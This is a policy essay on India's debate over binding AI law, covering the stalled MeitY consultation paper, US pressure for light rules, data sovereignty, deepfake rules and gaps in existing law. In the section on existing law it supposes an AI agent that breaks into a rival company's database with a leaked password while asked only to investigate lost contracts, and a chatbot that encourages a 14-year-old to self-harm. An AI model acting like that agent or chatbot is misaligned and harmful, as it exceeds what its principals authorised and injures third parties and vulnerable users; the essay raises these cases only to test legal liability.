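Most of the people asking for a law want it to protect users. The Standing Committee wrote about fraud and deepfakes, the private members' bills are about children, and the Home Ministry's examples are crimes against individuals. MeitY told the Standing Committee that it looks at AI through the "prism" of "user harm". Vaishnaw called safety the most important topic for the consultation paper, but he defined it as safety "related to AI use". His list of concerns did include cybersecurity. It also included psychological disorders, a risk that the *Guidelines* hardly discussed and that could lead to rules for chatbots that people confide in.

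Severe risks came up in the same hearings but did not make it into the recommendations. In January 2025 Dubey opened the first hearing by listing dangers including bioweapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. The Defence Ministry later told the Standing Committee that decisions made by machine learning cannot be verified and so are "likely to result in unintended outcomes" in weapons. The committee asked how to solve this problem, but the only law it asked for was one against misuse. Such a law would cover a criminal who uses a model to steal money, but it might not cover a model that causes damage nobody intended.

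There is less evidence that officials support duties on frontier models. IANS wrote in July that policymakers were working on a framework to address the risks of frontier models while leaving room for start-ups, but the article's quotations from Krishnan do not go that far. The anonymous officials in April wanted to cover developers of large language models, but as part of a framework for all AI companies. In neither case did officials commit to regulating how frontier developers test their models or decide to release them.

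Indian safety researchers have a different complaint, which is about research capacity. Mayank Vatsa said in October that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. The budget supports this complaint. MeitY told the Standing Committee that the IndiaAI Mission has set aside ₹20.46 crore (about 205 million rupees) over five years for Safe and Trusted AI, 0.2% of the total. Computing power gets ₹4,563 crore, more than 200 times as much.

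If Parliament required developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, the government would need people who could tell a serious test from a superficial one, and 0.2% of the Mission's budget will not pay for many of them. A user-protection law would be much easier to enforce at first, because MeitY and the courts already handle complaints about deepfakes. So even if the ministry wants both kinds of rules, it will probably get user protection first.

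One Act can still cover both user protection and frontier risks. People who care mainly about frontier risks have reason to fear that a law limited to user protection would end the debate over AI legislation. Supporters of user protection may have to wait for rules the ministry could write now if it tries to settle the much harder questions about advanced models first.

### A paper is not a bill

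The government's critics can object that it has promised only a discussion document, which creates no duties, and has not yet published it. After a consultation, the ministry would still have to write a bill, get the cabinet's approval and take it through both houses. The Digital India Act has been in preparation since 2023 without reaching Parliament.

The government's work on AI and copyright gives a more recent reason for doubt. Its committee finished a first working paper in December 2025 and said the second would follow in two months. By October 2026 the second paper did not exist, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). That story appeared four days before Vaishnaw promised the paper on AI regulation within a month.

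Krishnan had already given the ministry's answer on 3 July, when he told reporters that officials could draft a law but that he would not predict when it would come out, The Pioneer reported. His caution about timing is fair, because civil servants do not decide when the cabinet approves a bill. But it doesn't explain why the consultation paper hasn't appeared. A ministry can publish one whenever its minister agrees, and this minister had announced the paper himself.

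A second answer is that a rushed law would be worse than a late one. Krishnan called keeping the law in step with the technology "a fine line", and the 2024 advisory, which MeitY issued without consulting anyone and later withdrew, illustrates the risk of rushing. Defenders can also point to the deepfake rules, which MeitY issued quickly and without a bill, but MeitY cannot regulate developers who are not intermediaries in the same way.

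The paper was due by about 7 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that it had not appeared and that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of "global concerns over AI and encryption". Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and government networks, so a model that helped attackers break it would endanger India wherever the model was built.

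On a generous reading, the ministry had planned a paper about deepfakes and user harm, saw that this was too narrow, and is now adding the risks from advanced models. That would be good news for anyone who wants duties on frontier developers, and it fits with Krishnan's interest in what Washington was doing. On a less generous reading, the ministry is using new models as an excuse for delay, and could do so indefinitely because developers will keep releasing them. Both readings fit what the ministry has said so far. The generous one would be easier to believe if the ministry set a new publication date, or if the paper included specific questions about testing and releasing frontier models.

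MeitY may need time to work out what to ask of the companies that build the most advanced models, but that excuse is much weaker for the delay in protecting users. The ministry has been regulating deepfakes since February and could have consulted on stronger protection for users in November, as Vaishnaw promised.

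## The American case for light rules, and the Indian case for keeping control

While MeitY works on its consultation paper, American officials have made clear that they want India to build on American technology, rely on existing laws as far as possible and stay away from international governing bodies. Opposition politicians in India want the government to keep the power to inspect foreign companies' algorithms, tax their profits and store Indians' data at home. India's finance ministry shares much of that aim, although it is part of the government they are attacking. The dispute is mainly about who controls AI in India, and only partly about whether to make AI safer by law.

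### What American officials told India

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. His speech there, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), is the fullest version of the American argument for light rules.

Kratsios argued that countries fail to benefit from AI because they adopt it too slowly. He said people hold back because they do not trust the technology, and companies because they cannot predict the rules. He wanted governments to address both problems by updating existing rules for each sector and use, so that companies could expect future rules to resemble current ones. He accepted that some rules are necessary to earn public trust, and said the Trump administration was helping American legislators write a national framework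 to protect children, workers and intellectual property.

In February, India's own policy was close to this. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* also leave the regulation of AI applications to sector regulators, and the summit's declaration endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures". MeriTalk, an American government-technology news site, found that wording in line with the Trump administration's positions.

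Kratsios went further than the *Guidelines* on safety, saying that AI policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and isolates developing countries. He gave no evidence, though compliance costs do weigh more on small firms, and companies may launch products later in countries with strict rules. But Kratsios also said that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A duty to test models that applied only to companies of that size would do little to shield them from smaller rivals.

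Kratsios was bluntest about international bodies: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and that international efforts are either symbolic or deprive countries of self-determination. An Indian AI law would fit this view, since India's own Parliament would pass it. Kratsios also listed "sovereign policies" among the things a country should control. Vaishnaw could therefore quote the speech to defend a binding rule, though Kratsios clearly hoped for a light one.

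### The offer and the pledge

The United States is also offering India help. *India and the United States* (Raja Mohan, 2026) explains that in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up exports of the "American AI stack", a package of chips, servers, models, security software and applications. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists further measures announced in New Delhi. The Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages. Several American agencies will offer financing, alongside a new fund at the World Bank, and Peace Corps volunteers will help public services use AI. The announcement did not make light regulation a condition of this help.

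Raja Mohan, a foreign-policy scholar at the Institute of South Asian Studies, thinks India needs the partnership because no other country can match American computing power, research and private innovation. Washington gets access to Indian engineers, data and a very large market.

On 20 February, India joined Pax Silica, and the Indian and US governments issued a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". According to the text in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), they pledge to "adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" that advance innovation and promote investment, and they want to leave behind "the paralysis of fear". They describe failing to lead in AI, rather than the advance of AI itself, as a significant risk to the free world. Krishnan signed for India, according to Gulf Today (2026).

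The pledge probably restricts India less than it seems to. Most of the statement describes aims, and it names no kind of law that either country must avoid. By July Krishnan was calling for separate AI legislation, so he evidently saw no conflict with what he had signed. Supporters of a law can argue that clear rules attract investment, which is close to what Kratsios said about certainty. American officials can quote the pledge against any Indian rule they dislike. They have had chances to do so, such as in November, when visiting trade officials raised AI with Indian ministries, according to Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026).

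In June, 35 countries signed a similar statement at a Pax Silica summit, South Asian Herald (2026) reported. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is milder than the February text. Its signatories "support" policies that promote innovation, whereas India and the United States had pledged to adopt them. It also drops the phrase about fear and adds workers and citizens to start-ups as those whom regulation should empower. India therefore signed stronger language in February than the United States accepted in the larger group in June.

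Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, concluded from the June statement that the future of AI would depend on who builds first and builds the most capacity, not on "who regulates first". That conclusion is stronger than the statement's text supports.

In September the G20 countries, including India, agreed on "Carolina principles" for emerging technology. These recommend applying existing sector rules where appropriate and keeping new regulations for novel issues, according to IANS's *US sees India as 'extraordinary' AI partner, says Howard Lutnick* (2026). That leaves India plenty of room to pass a new law, because Vaishnaw's main argument for one is novelty.

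### Shared standards and competition with China

The most detailed plan for an American–Indian approach is ORF America's *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*. The think tank wrote it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that works on technological rivalry, after meetings with more than 120 experts in Washington and Delhi. Its recommendations cover applications, infrastructure, talent and policy. Those on infrastructure include faster permits for data centres and exports of used American chips that are still good enough for many Indian purposes.

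The policy recommendations are less hostile to rules than Kratsios's speech. The two countries' standards bodies would form a council to agree on yearly priorities for standards, including how to test and certify the safety and cybersecurity of AI systems. They would also look for ways to recognise each other's certificates. With mutual recognition, an Indian company that had its medical software tested in Bengaluru could sell it in Boston without paying for a second round of tests.

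Mutual recognition could make a binding Indian law cheaper to obey, since an American developer could satisfy it with a test done in the United States. But India would have to accept the American test even if it was weaker than India's own. The council's standards would also include voluntary guidelines, so a company could still decline to be tested unless one of the governments made testing compulsory.

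ORF America and its partner also propose a public campaign to present AI as an aid to human intelligence, explain the safety of "narrow AI" and counter "anti-AI narratives". It would be odd for a government to run such a campaign before it could check whether the products were safe.

American technology companies stand to gain from common standards and easier access to the Indian market. The think tanks thank contributors from the chipmaker AMD, Microsoft Research India and the Business Software Alliance, an industry lobby. They also thank Indian companies and a member of MeitY's own summit secretariat. Taking part in the discussions does not commit any of these contributors to the recommendations.

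The case for hurrying is largely about competition with China. According to the compact, the countries that deploy useful AI most widely will shape the next generation of global leadership, and India can help persuade other developing countries to choose American and Indian platforms over "adversarial alternatives". When India joined Pax Silica, Sergio Gor, the American ambassador, said the choice was whether innovation happens in Bangalore and Silicon Valley or in "surveillance states", Asianet Newsable reported.

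This is a good argument for cooperating on chips and minerals. Raja Mohan notes that shortages in 2025 exposed how far the world depends on Chinese refining. But it is a poor argument for light regulation, because China has separate laws for different uses of AI, and they have not stopped it from becoming the competitor that American officials worry about. Some Indians also reject the idea that they must choose a side. In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, described India as the country that most confidently refuses to see AI as a race between the United States and China.

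### The opposition and the economists

Rahul Gandhi, who leads the opposition in the lower house of Parliament, made the case for control on 11 February 2026, days before the summit. India and the United States had just announced the framework of a trade deal that commits them to address barriers to digital trade. Gandhi accused Prime Minister Narendra Modi of surrendering to an American "chokehold". He said that under the deal India would struggle to store its people's data safely in India, to get foreign companies to be transparent about their source code and algorithms, and to tax the profits those companies make from Indian data, according to Lokmat Times' *Rahul Gandhi flags digital trade relaxation in India-US interim trade deal* (2026).

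Gandhi argues that data is a national resource. A few foreign companies, including the owners of WhatsApp, YouTube and Android, hold most of the data Indians produce online. If India cannot set terms for how this data is used, those companies will turn it into AI products and sell them back to Indians, and India will earn little from either step.

India's economic argument for keeping control is older than the AI boom. In 1998 members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded films and software. India first raised concerns about the agreement in 2001 and later pushed to end it. In 2024 the members set it to expire by 31 March 2026. In a 2019 paper for the UN's trade and development agency, the economist Rashmi Banga studied 49 digital products and estimated that the agreement cost developing countries $10 billion a year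 in revenue at the highest duties they are allowed to charge, or $5.1 billion at the rates they normally apply. India has also argued that the free flow of data strengthens platforms that are already dominant. Kugler recounts this history in *The Great Disconnect in India's Digital Trade Policy* and disagrees with India's conclusion.

Kugler, a trade lawyer, points out that India is a major exporter of digital services. Information and communications technology makes up about 13% of its economy, so Indian companies would suffer if other countries put up the same barriers. This is a serious objection to duties and restrictions on data flows, but a weaker one to a right to inspect algorithms, which would do Indian exporters little harm if other countries adopted it too.

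She also notes that the United States wanted the same freedom in October 2023, when the Biden administration withdrew its proposals for international rules on data flows, data storage and source code. Kugler concludes that both countries avoided such commitments to keep room for domestic policy. The parallel makes it harder to dismiss the Indian position as simple protectionism.

### The finance ministry's version

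The finance ministry set out its own strategy in the 2025–26 Economic Survey's chapter *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, warning that relying on foreign multinationals for AI would leave India "vulnerable to shifts in geopolitics" and could limit its diplomatic choices. The ministry published the Survey before the two governments announced the framework for the trade deal, so the absence of Gandhi's criticism of the deal from the chapter is not evidence that the ministry's economists approved of it.

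The ministry does not want India to compete with OpenAI or Google at the frontier because it expects that would cost far too much. It prefers small models that can run on ordinary phones and computers and are built for particular tasks, such as screening for cancer or finding leaks in a city's water supply. It also favours open models, which Indian developers can adapt without depending on one supplier.

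The ministry's economists simulated ten years of Indian data centre growth to see what limits it. In their main scenario, where demand grows by 24% a year, operators first have trouble raising money and then spend most of the decade waiting for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. When the economists made borrowing easier and raised demand, more projects got as far as ordering GPUs, but they also had to wait for them. The ministry calls this a stress test, not a forecast, but the results suggest that money alone will not end India's dependence on foreign hardware.

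The chapter's boldest proposals concern data. Companies that use large amounts of Indians' personal data, for instance to train a general-purpose model, could process it abroad but would have to keep an up-to-date copy in India. Indian regulators could trace where the data came from and how the company used it. If necessary, they could order the company to delete data, retrain a model or suspend the model's use. Companies that earn a lot from Indian data would also have to contribute to Indian AI, but could choose how, for example by paying for research or training models locally.

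The power to order a developer to retrain a frontier model would be much stronger than anything in the *Guidelines*, because retraining could be very expensive. The ministry thinks the government could begin introducing the auditing duties through rules under the data protection Act, without a new law. In general, though, it wants binding obligations to come last, after India has built its institutions and gained experience. It also prefers oversight by existing sector regulators to a "single omnibus AI law".

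The Economic Survey seems to have had some influence. It proposed a council to sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", and the government later gave almost the same task to the AIGEG. The chief economic adviser, whose office writes the Survey, is a member of that group.

### How each side answers the other

American officials have tried to define "sovereignty" on their own terms. Kratsios defined it as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people, and called complete self-containment "unrealistic for any country". In June Helberg warned that politicians abroad could use digital sovereignty as a weapon and push their countries to spend billions reinventing technology that already exists (Kulkarni, *US Official Urges Nations Not To Re-Invent AI Stack*, 2026). He wanted countries to spend the money on the next generation of inventions rather than on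 inferior copies of the current one (ANI, *US Warns on AI Sovereignty Costs, Hails India as Key Tech Ally*, 2026).

This argument is a fair answer to anyone who wants India to build everything itself, and the finance ministry agrees, calling complete self-sufficiency "neither feasible nor efficient" in its Economic Survey. But the argument does not answer Gandhi, whose demands about data, source code and taxes do not require India to rebuild anything.

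Kratsios came closer to answering Gandhi when he promised that American companies would build independent infrastructure for their partners and help them keep sensitive data within their borders. "They build it; it's yours", he said. That would meet the demand for local storage but would not let India inspect a model, because the owner of a data centre cannot see how a proprietary model running there was trained or what its developer changed in the latest update. Open models give their users more control, and American officials say partners are free to choose them. But open models do not give partners that independence at the frontier. According to IANS, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told reporters in September that "the frontier models are clearly American models".

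The Indian side's best reply is that American policy can change from one president to the next. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put India in a second tier of countries and capped its imports of GPUs. Kratsios, speaking in Delhi, cited Trump's repeal of the caps as proof of American goodwill, but India had little say in either decision. By June 2026 Krishnan was saying of access to advanced models that "We can't have abrupt cut-offs", according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026).

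A binding AI law would not solve this problem, because India can fine a company for breaking its rules but cannot make a foreign government keep supplying chips or models. To secure those supplies, India needs other suppliers, its own capacity or something the Americans want in return.

### Wanting control is not the same as wanting safety

When Gandhi spoke of storing data "safely", he meant keeping it secure and in India. Storing a chatbot's data in Mumbai and taxing its developer in India would not stop it from encouraging a teenager to hurt herself. Access to source code could help an inspector somewhat more. But a model's behaviour comes mostly from its training, so the inspector would learn more from testing the model, which Gandhi did not ask for, than from reading its code.

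The safety section of the finance ministry's Economic Survey calls it "non-negotiable" that the results of safety evaluations become public, and cites an independent group's finding that large AI companies obscure how they test their models. It recommends regular red-teaming, protection for whistle-blowers, and joint evaluations of high-risk models with the British or American government institutes that do this work. It also warns that AI combined with cheap gene-editing kits could let someone with no formal training engineer a pathogen. The section gives no source for this claim, but the warning shows that part of the government was thinking about severe misuse before Vaishnaw and Krishnan began to call for a law.

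The ministry did not explain how to enforce any of this. It wants companies to publish their test results but opposes a single AI law. Neither the sector regulators nor the AI Safety Institute has clear authority to make a developer hand over a general-purpose model for testing.

India could also make AI safer without pursuing sovereignty. Parliament could require every large developer to show test results from a recognised laboratory, possibly in London or Washington, while letting data move freely and giving up digital taxes. American companies would probably find this easier to accept than an order to keep copies of their training data in India.

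The two aims conflict in one respect. The Economic Survey proposes lighter data duties for start-ups and for companies building "sovereign models", to help Indian developers catch up. A safety law that copied this exemption would require tests of American models but not of Indian ones, even though a model that helps someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous wherever it was trained.

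## Whether existing law covers the harms

In December 2025 the government told Parliament that existing laws could deal with the harms of AI, but by October 2026 Vaishnaw had concluded that they could not. Four cases help test the two views: a deepfake of a public figure, a biased loan decision, a chatbot that harms a child, and an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems. Existing law covers the deepfake best, since India has written AI rules for it, and the agent worst, because Parliament wrote the hacking offence with human intentions in mind.

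### A deepfake of a public figure

Suppose a fraudster makes a video in which a film star recommends a fake investment scheme. The fraudster has probably committed identity theft and cheating by impersonation, each of which carries up to three years in prison under the IT Act, and perhaps forgery and defamation under the criminal code. To convict under the IT Act, prosecutors have to prove fraud or dishonesty and find the fraudster, which is often harder. According to Kumar, Krishnan said in July that many providers of VPNs, which hide a user's location, do not register in India and serve Indians from abroad.

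The star mostly needs the video to disappear quickly. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), the February amendments to the IT Rules, are meant to achieve this. They apply to "synthetically generated information", which means sounds, images or video created or altered by computer to look authentic and show a person or event that people would probably take for real. An obvious cartoon of a minister is therefore not covered. The definition doesn't depend on the maker's intent, so a convincing clip of the minister resigning counts even if it was meant as a joke.

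The definition excludes routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction and noise reduction, as long as it does not materially change the meaning. It also excludes slides, teaching materials and research with hypothetical content, unless the result is a false document. It does not cover tools that only translate material or make it more accessible. MeitY stressed in its FAQ that "not every AI-assisted creation or editing" counts, India TV (2026) reported. The definition also excludes text, according to the law firm Freshfields' briefing *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*.

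A service that lets people create or share synthetic content must take reasonable technical measures to stop illegal material. The amendments list four kinds: sexual or privacy-invading material, false documents, material about making or obtaining explosives or weapons, and depictions likely to deceive people about what somebody did or whether an event happened. The film star's video is in the last group, so the service should block it. The definition of synthetic content excludes text, so the ban on weapons material covers a realistic AI video about building a bomb but not a chatbot's written instructions.

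Other synthetic content must carry a prominent label, which for audio is a spoken notice at the start. Where technically feasible, the embedded metadata must identify the tool used, and the service must not let users remove the metadata or the label. Before publishing a post, social networks with more than five million users in India must ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer, and add the label themselves if it is. A network that knowingly allows synthetic content that breaks these rules has failed in its due diligence and can lose its safe harbour.

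MeitY's first draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of the image, but the final text requires only that they be prominent, according to Freshfields. In April 2026 the ministry proposed requiring "continuous and clearly visible display of such label throughout the duration of the content", ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) reports. At present a platform can arguably comply by showing the label for only the first few seconds, so viewers of a copy that cuts the opening would not see it. The proposal would fix that, but it would do little about a fraudster who uses an open model that adds no label, because the platform's own detection tools are then the only safeguard.

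The amendments also cut the time limits for removing content. A platform now has three hours, down from 36, to take down unlawful material after a court order or a written notice from an authorised official (SCC Online, 2026). This limit applies whether or not AI made the material. For complaints people make directly to a platform about sexual images of themselves or about impersonation, including morphed images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. For most other complaints, it fell from 15 days to seven. MeitY made these changes quickly, and 16 days later its *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected two references to the criminal codes.

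Three hours is very little time to check whether a notice is justified. A platform risks losing its safe harbour if it leaves the content up, and the amendments expressly protect it if it removes the content, so it has good reason to remove the content before checking the notice. The December advisory on passing takedown notices to users should help people whose lawful posts are removed, but it does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A, Hindustan Times reported.

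### What the courts add

*Borrowed Clothes* (Verma, 2026) reports that in almost any week of 2026, a film star, cricketer or television personality was in the Delhi High Court complaining that someone online was using their face. In theory, they can instead complain to the platform and have such a video removed within two hours.

A court can do more than a complaints desk. In October the Delhi High Court protected Kangana Ranaut, an actor and member of Parliament, against deepfakes and also against false quotations, which the labelling rules would not cover in plain text (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights*). An order for the actor Kriti Sanon also covered unauthorised merchandise (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Delhi High Court Protects Kriti Sanon's Personality Rights*). The news anchor Rajat Sharma won a permanent ban against the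 channels and people that had circulated deepfakes of him (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes*).

But these suits take a lot of work. In *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), the cricketer Abhishek Sharma had to name 19 defendants in the Delhi High Court. "Ashok Kumar" is the name Indian courts use for an unknown wrongdoer. The others are eight social media accounts, four businesses, Amazon, Flipkart, Meta, X and two government departments. Amazon, Meta and X belong to groups that develop AI models, but they are listed with the accounts and sellers that use their platforms. Such suits put pressure on whoever spreads an image, and rarely on the developer of the tool that made it.

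Orders also tend to cover particular items. Thapliyal (2026) reports in *Delhi High Court Protects Actor Vijay Deverakonda's Personality Rights Against AI Deepfakes* that the court told platforms to remove "identified content" about the actor. A copy posted later will need another request. The Bombay High Court's August order on the minister Nitin Gadkari and false claims about an ethanol programme was also limited to identified material.

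The legal basis for these orders is thin. No Indian statute names personality rights, and Verma complains that lawyers therefore have to borrow from laws written for other purposes. Judges have drawn on privacy, copyright and the rule against passing off goods as someone else's. Commercial law suits a fake advertisement much better than a deepfake made out of spite, where nobody is selling anything. *Rethinking Personality Rights In Age Of Non-Commercial Deepfakes* (Chaurasia, 2026) addresses that harder case.

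Every plaintiff named here is famous, partly because newspapers report on celebrities, so these cases do not prove that ordinary people always fail. But a schoolteacher in Patna who is targeted by a deepfake is unlikely to hire a Delhi barrister, so she depends on the platform obeying the two-hour rule. Platforms' record of compliance is not encouraging. MeitY sent Meta a notice after reports of paid advertisements on its platforms involving child sexual abuse material. Nadkarni writes that later research found AI-generated abusive advertisements still appearing, even though the February amendments ban such material outright.

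*Regulation By Injunction* (Verma and Luthra, 2026) describes the result as courts shaping AI policy before the law has settled how to govern the technology. The government seems to accept that there is a problem. In November it was considering making platforms liable for content their algorithms promote and letting users seek faster removal of deepfakes (Business Standard, *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms*, 2026). Parliament would probably have to amend Section 79 to create that liability, but better enforcement of the two-hour limit would not require an amendment.

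### A biased loan decision

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan to a shopkeeper from a disadvantaged caste, but would have approved her if it had ignored her postcode. The Reserve Bank's fair-practice rules forbid lenders to discriminate by sex, caste or religion, and require banks to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing. These rules apply whatever software the bank uses. The bank is responsible even if it bought the system from a supplier, because the Reserve Bank does not let banks outsource their legal duties. A state-owned bank is also subject to the Constitution's ban on discrimination by the state, which the shopkeeper can enforce in a High Court. India has no equivalent general law against discrimination by private companies.

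So the law forbids the decision and makes the bank liable for it, but proving the case is much harder. The system did not take caste as an input, and the written reason may only be "low credit score". To show that the system used postcodes as a proxy for caste, the shopkeeper would need to compare the bank's decisions on thousands of applicants, and only the bank has those records. She can complain to the bank and then to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman, but the 2021 ombudsman scheme excludes complaints about a lender's commercial judgment, and the bank will argue that refusing a loan is a commercial judgment. The Reserve Bank could fine the bank, but she would not receive the money.

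The data protection Act should eventually help, because it lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves and provides for algorithm audits. It will not be fully in force until May 2027, but according to Nishith Desai Associates, MeitY was privately telling companies in early 2026 that it might bring the date forward for large firms.

Financial regulators' documents on AI differ widely in legal force. The Reserve Bank's framework of August 2025 recommends that lenders adopt board-approved AI policies, tell customers when they are dealing with AI and report AI incidents. A committee wrote the framework, and it does not bind banks until the Reserve Bank turns it into directions.

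The Securities and Exchange Board has gone further. Since February 2025, its regulations have made any firm it supervises that uses an AI tool, whether built or bought, solely responsible for the tool's output, the security of investors' data and compliance with the law. The Board has also required stockbrokers and mutual funds to report their use of AI since 2019. Both requirements are binding, unlike the proposals on testing, governance and bias in the Board's June 2025 consultation paper.

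A rule like the Securities Board's would do little for the shopkeeper, because the bank is already responsible for its system. She needs evidence, which the Reserve Bank could supply by directing lenders to test their systems for caste and sex bias and keep the results. The Reserve Bank already has the power to do this, so the supporters of existing law have a good case on loans, but it has so far failed to use that power.

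### A chatbot that harms a child

Suppose a 14-year-old confides in a chatbot for months and it encourages her to injure herself. The February amendments would not apply, because the conversation is in text. Criminal law would not help much more. Abetting a child's suicide is a very serious offence, but prosecutors would have to show that a person or company instigated or intentionally aided it, and nobody at the developer wrote or even read the messages.

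Her parents' best chance of compensation may be the Consumer Protection Act, which covers personal injury and can make a manufacturer liable for a defective design or a missing warning without proof of negligence. However, the Act describes a product as something in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which does not fit a language model well. The parents could complain of a deficient service instead, but the Act excludes services provided free of charge. If their daughter used the free version, they may therefore have no claim under the Act, unless a court accepts that her data counted as payment.

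They could also bring a civil suit for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed their daughter a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her injury. Causation would be very difficult to prove, since a girl who talks to a chatbot for months may well have other troubles. The developer also holds the most important evidence, the results of its own tests before release.

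The data protection Act addresses the problem more directly. Once it is fully in force, a company will need a parent's consent to process the data of anyone under 18 and must not process it in ways likely to damage the child's well-being. Fines can reach ₹200 crore (two billion rupees). Supporters of existing law can fairly cite these duties on developers. But the fines go to the state, so the family would still have to seek compensation elsewhere. It is also unclear whether a harmful reply counts as harmful "processing", and the Data Protection Board would have to decide.

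### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

If the parents sue, the developer may argue that it is an intermediary protected by Section 79. When Tewari asked about this in July, Prasada replied that the answer depends on the service and its functions. Tewari also asked whether the government would write separate rules for services that create content and services that host it. The government said only that it was still consulting and that any new law would go through the normal legislative process, according to Outlook India.

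Prasada's reply was unhelpful, though probably correct. The IT Act defines an intermediary in relation to "any particular electronic records", so a company can be an intermediary for some content and not for other content. If the girl uploads an essay and the company stores it, the company is holding a record on her behalf. When the model composes a reply, the company does not seem to be carrying anyone else's record. Section 79 protects a service only for "third party" information that it did not select or modify. An expert quoted in Scroll's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* made this argument in 2024, after a minister accused Google's Gemini of breaking the IT Rules with an answer about the prime minister. He said a chatbot learns from millions of opinions and does not pass on any particular person's.

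If the developer is an intermediary, it can claim immunity from the parents' suit, but it must follow the IT Rules on complaints, takedowns and labels. If it is not an intermediary, the IT Rules do not apply to it, and the parents can sue, though they still have to prove their case.

This also creates a weakness in the deepfake rules. The duty to block and label synthetic content falls on "an intermediary" that offers a tool for making it. A company that runs an image generator could argue that it makes the images itself, so it is not an intermediary and has no such duty. Making that argument would mean giving up safe harbour, which a social network would never risk, but a company that only generates images might, especially if it has no offices in India. MeitY could discourage the argument by treating all such companies as intermediaries, but that would strengthen their claim to immunity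 when someone sues them.

Courts can settle the question only when a suitable case arrives, and that can take years. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for training its models on ANI's articles. Nadkarni reports that the court did not rule on interim relief until 24 July 2026, when it refused ANI's request and provisionally found that storing the articles for training was fair dealing. The case suggests that a foreign developer has to defend itself in an Indian court. Parliament could settle the status of chatbots by amending one definition, as the *Guidelines* recommended, without passing a general AI law.

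### An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems

Suppose a logistics company in Pune tells an AI agent to find out why it keeps losing contracts, and the agent uses a leaked password to get into a rival's database. If a manager had ordered the break-in, the law would be simple to apply. Section 66 of the IT Act punishes unauthorised access with up to three years in prison, whatever tool the hacker uses. The Act also covers attacks from abroad on computers in India.

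Without such an order, the criminal case probably fails, because Section 66 applies only to a person who acts "dishonestly or fraudulently". The manager wanted an explanation and the developer wanted to sell a useful product, so neither seems to meet that test, and a court cannot convict an AI agent.

The rival has a better civil claim. Section 43 provides compensation for unauthorised access and does not mention dishonesty. It requires that a "person" gained access, but a court would probably treat the agent as the Pune company's tool, much as it would an ordinary program. A government adjudicating officer can hear claims up to ₹5 crore (50 million rupees), and larger ones go to the courts. The rival would have to prove the break-in, its losses and whose agent was responsible. CERT-In's log-keeping rule should make that easier.

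The developer is much harder to hold liable. It did not choose the target, and its contract with the Pune company probably limits its liability for the agent's actions. The rival could sue the developer for negligence, but no Indian rule sets how carefully a developer must test an agent, so the judge would have little to measure its conduct against. Once the data protection Act is fully in force, the rival would have a more definite legal duty than the developer, despite being a victim of the break-in. It could be fined up to ₹250 crore if customers' data leaked because its security was poor.

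MeitY's proposed power to make its advisories binding would not fill this gap. Under the draft in MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), each advisory would have to name its legal basis and relate to duties the IT Rules already place on intermediaries. Those duties do not include testing an agent before release, and the developer may not be an intermediary.

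CERT-In is better placed to act. The IT Act lets it issue directions to any company to prevent cybersecurity incidents, and it could try to use this power to require developers to test AI agents for unauthorised hacking before selling them in India. A developer might challenge the direction in court as too broad a use of a power meant for network security. Even if CERT-In won, it could demand tests only for dangers to computer systems, not for whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

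## What a binding law could require, and whom it could reach

No Indian rule specifies how carefully the developer of an AI agent must test it before release. A new Act could create that duty, or it could deal only with deepfakes and require nothing of developers. Officials who want a law have not said which kind they mean. Their statements, and those of people in the industry, point to four possible forms, which Parliament could combine.

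| Form of law | Whom it binds | What they must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and user harm | Platforms, image and voice generators, perhaps chatbots | Label and remove content, protect children, answer complaints | MeitY and the courts |
| High-risk uses | Banks, hospitals, employers and others that use AI to make decisions about people | Test for errors and bias, keep records, let a person review decisions | Sector regulators, where they exist |
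| Frontier development | The few companies that build the most capable models | Test for dangerous abilities, guard the model against theft, report serious incidents | A national testing body |
| Approval before release | Developers of models above some threshold | Submit the model and wait for permission | A licensing authority |

### Synthetic content and user harm

India's IT Rules already contain much of what a binding law could require, and MeitY can tighten them quickly. An Act could add what the rules lack, such as compensation for victims and duties on chatbots that are not intermediaries.

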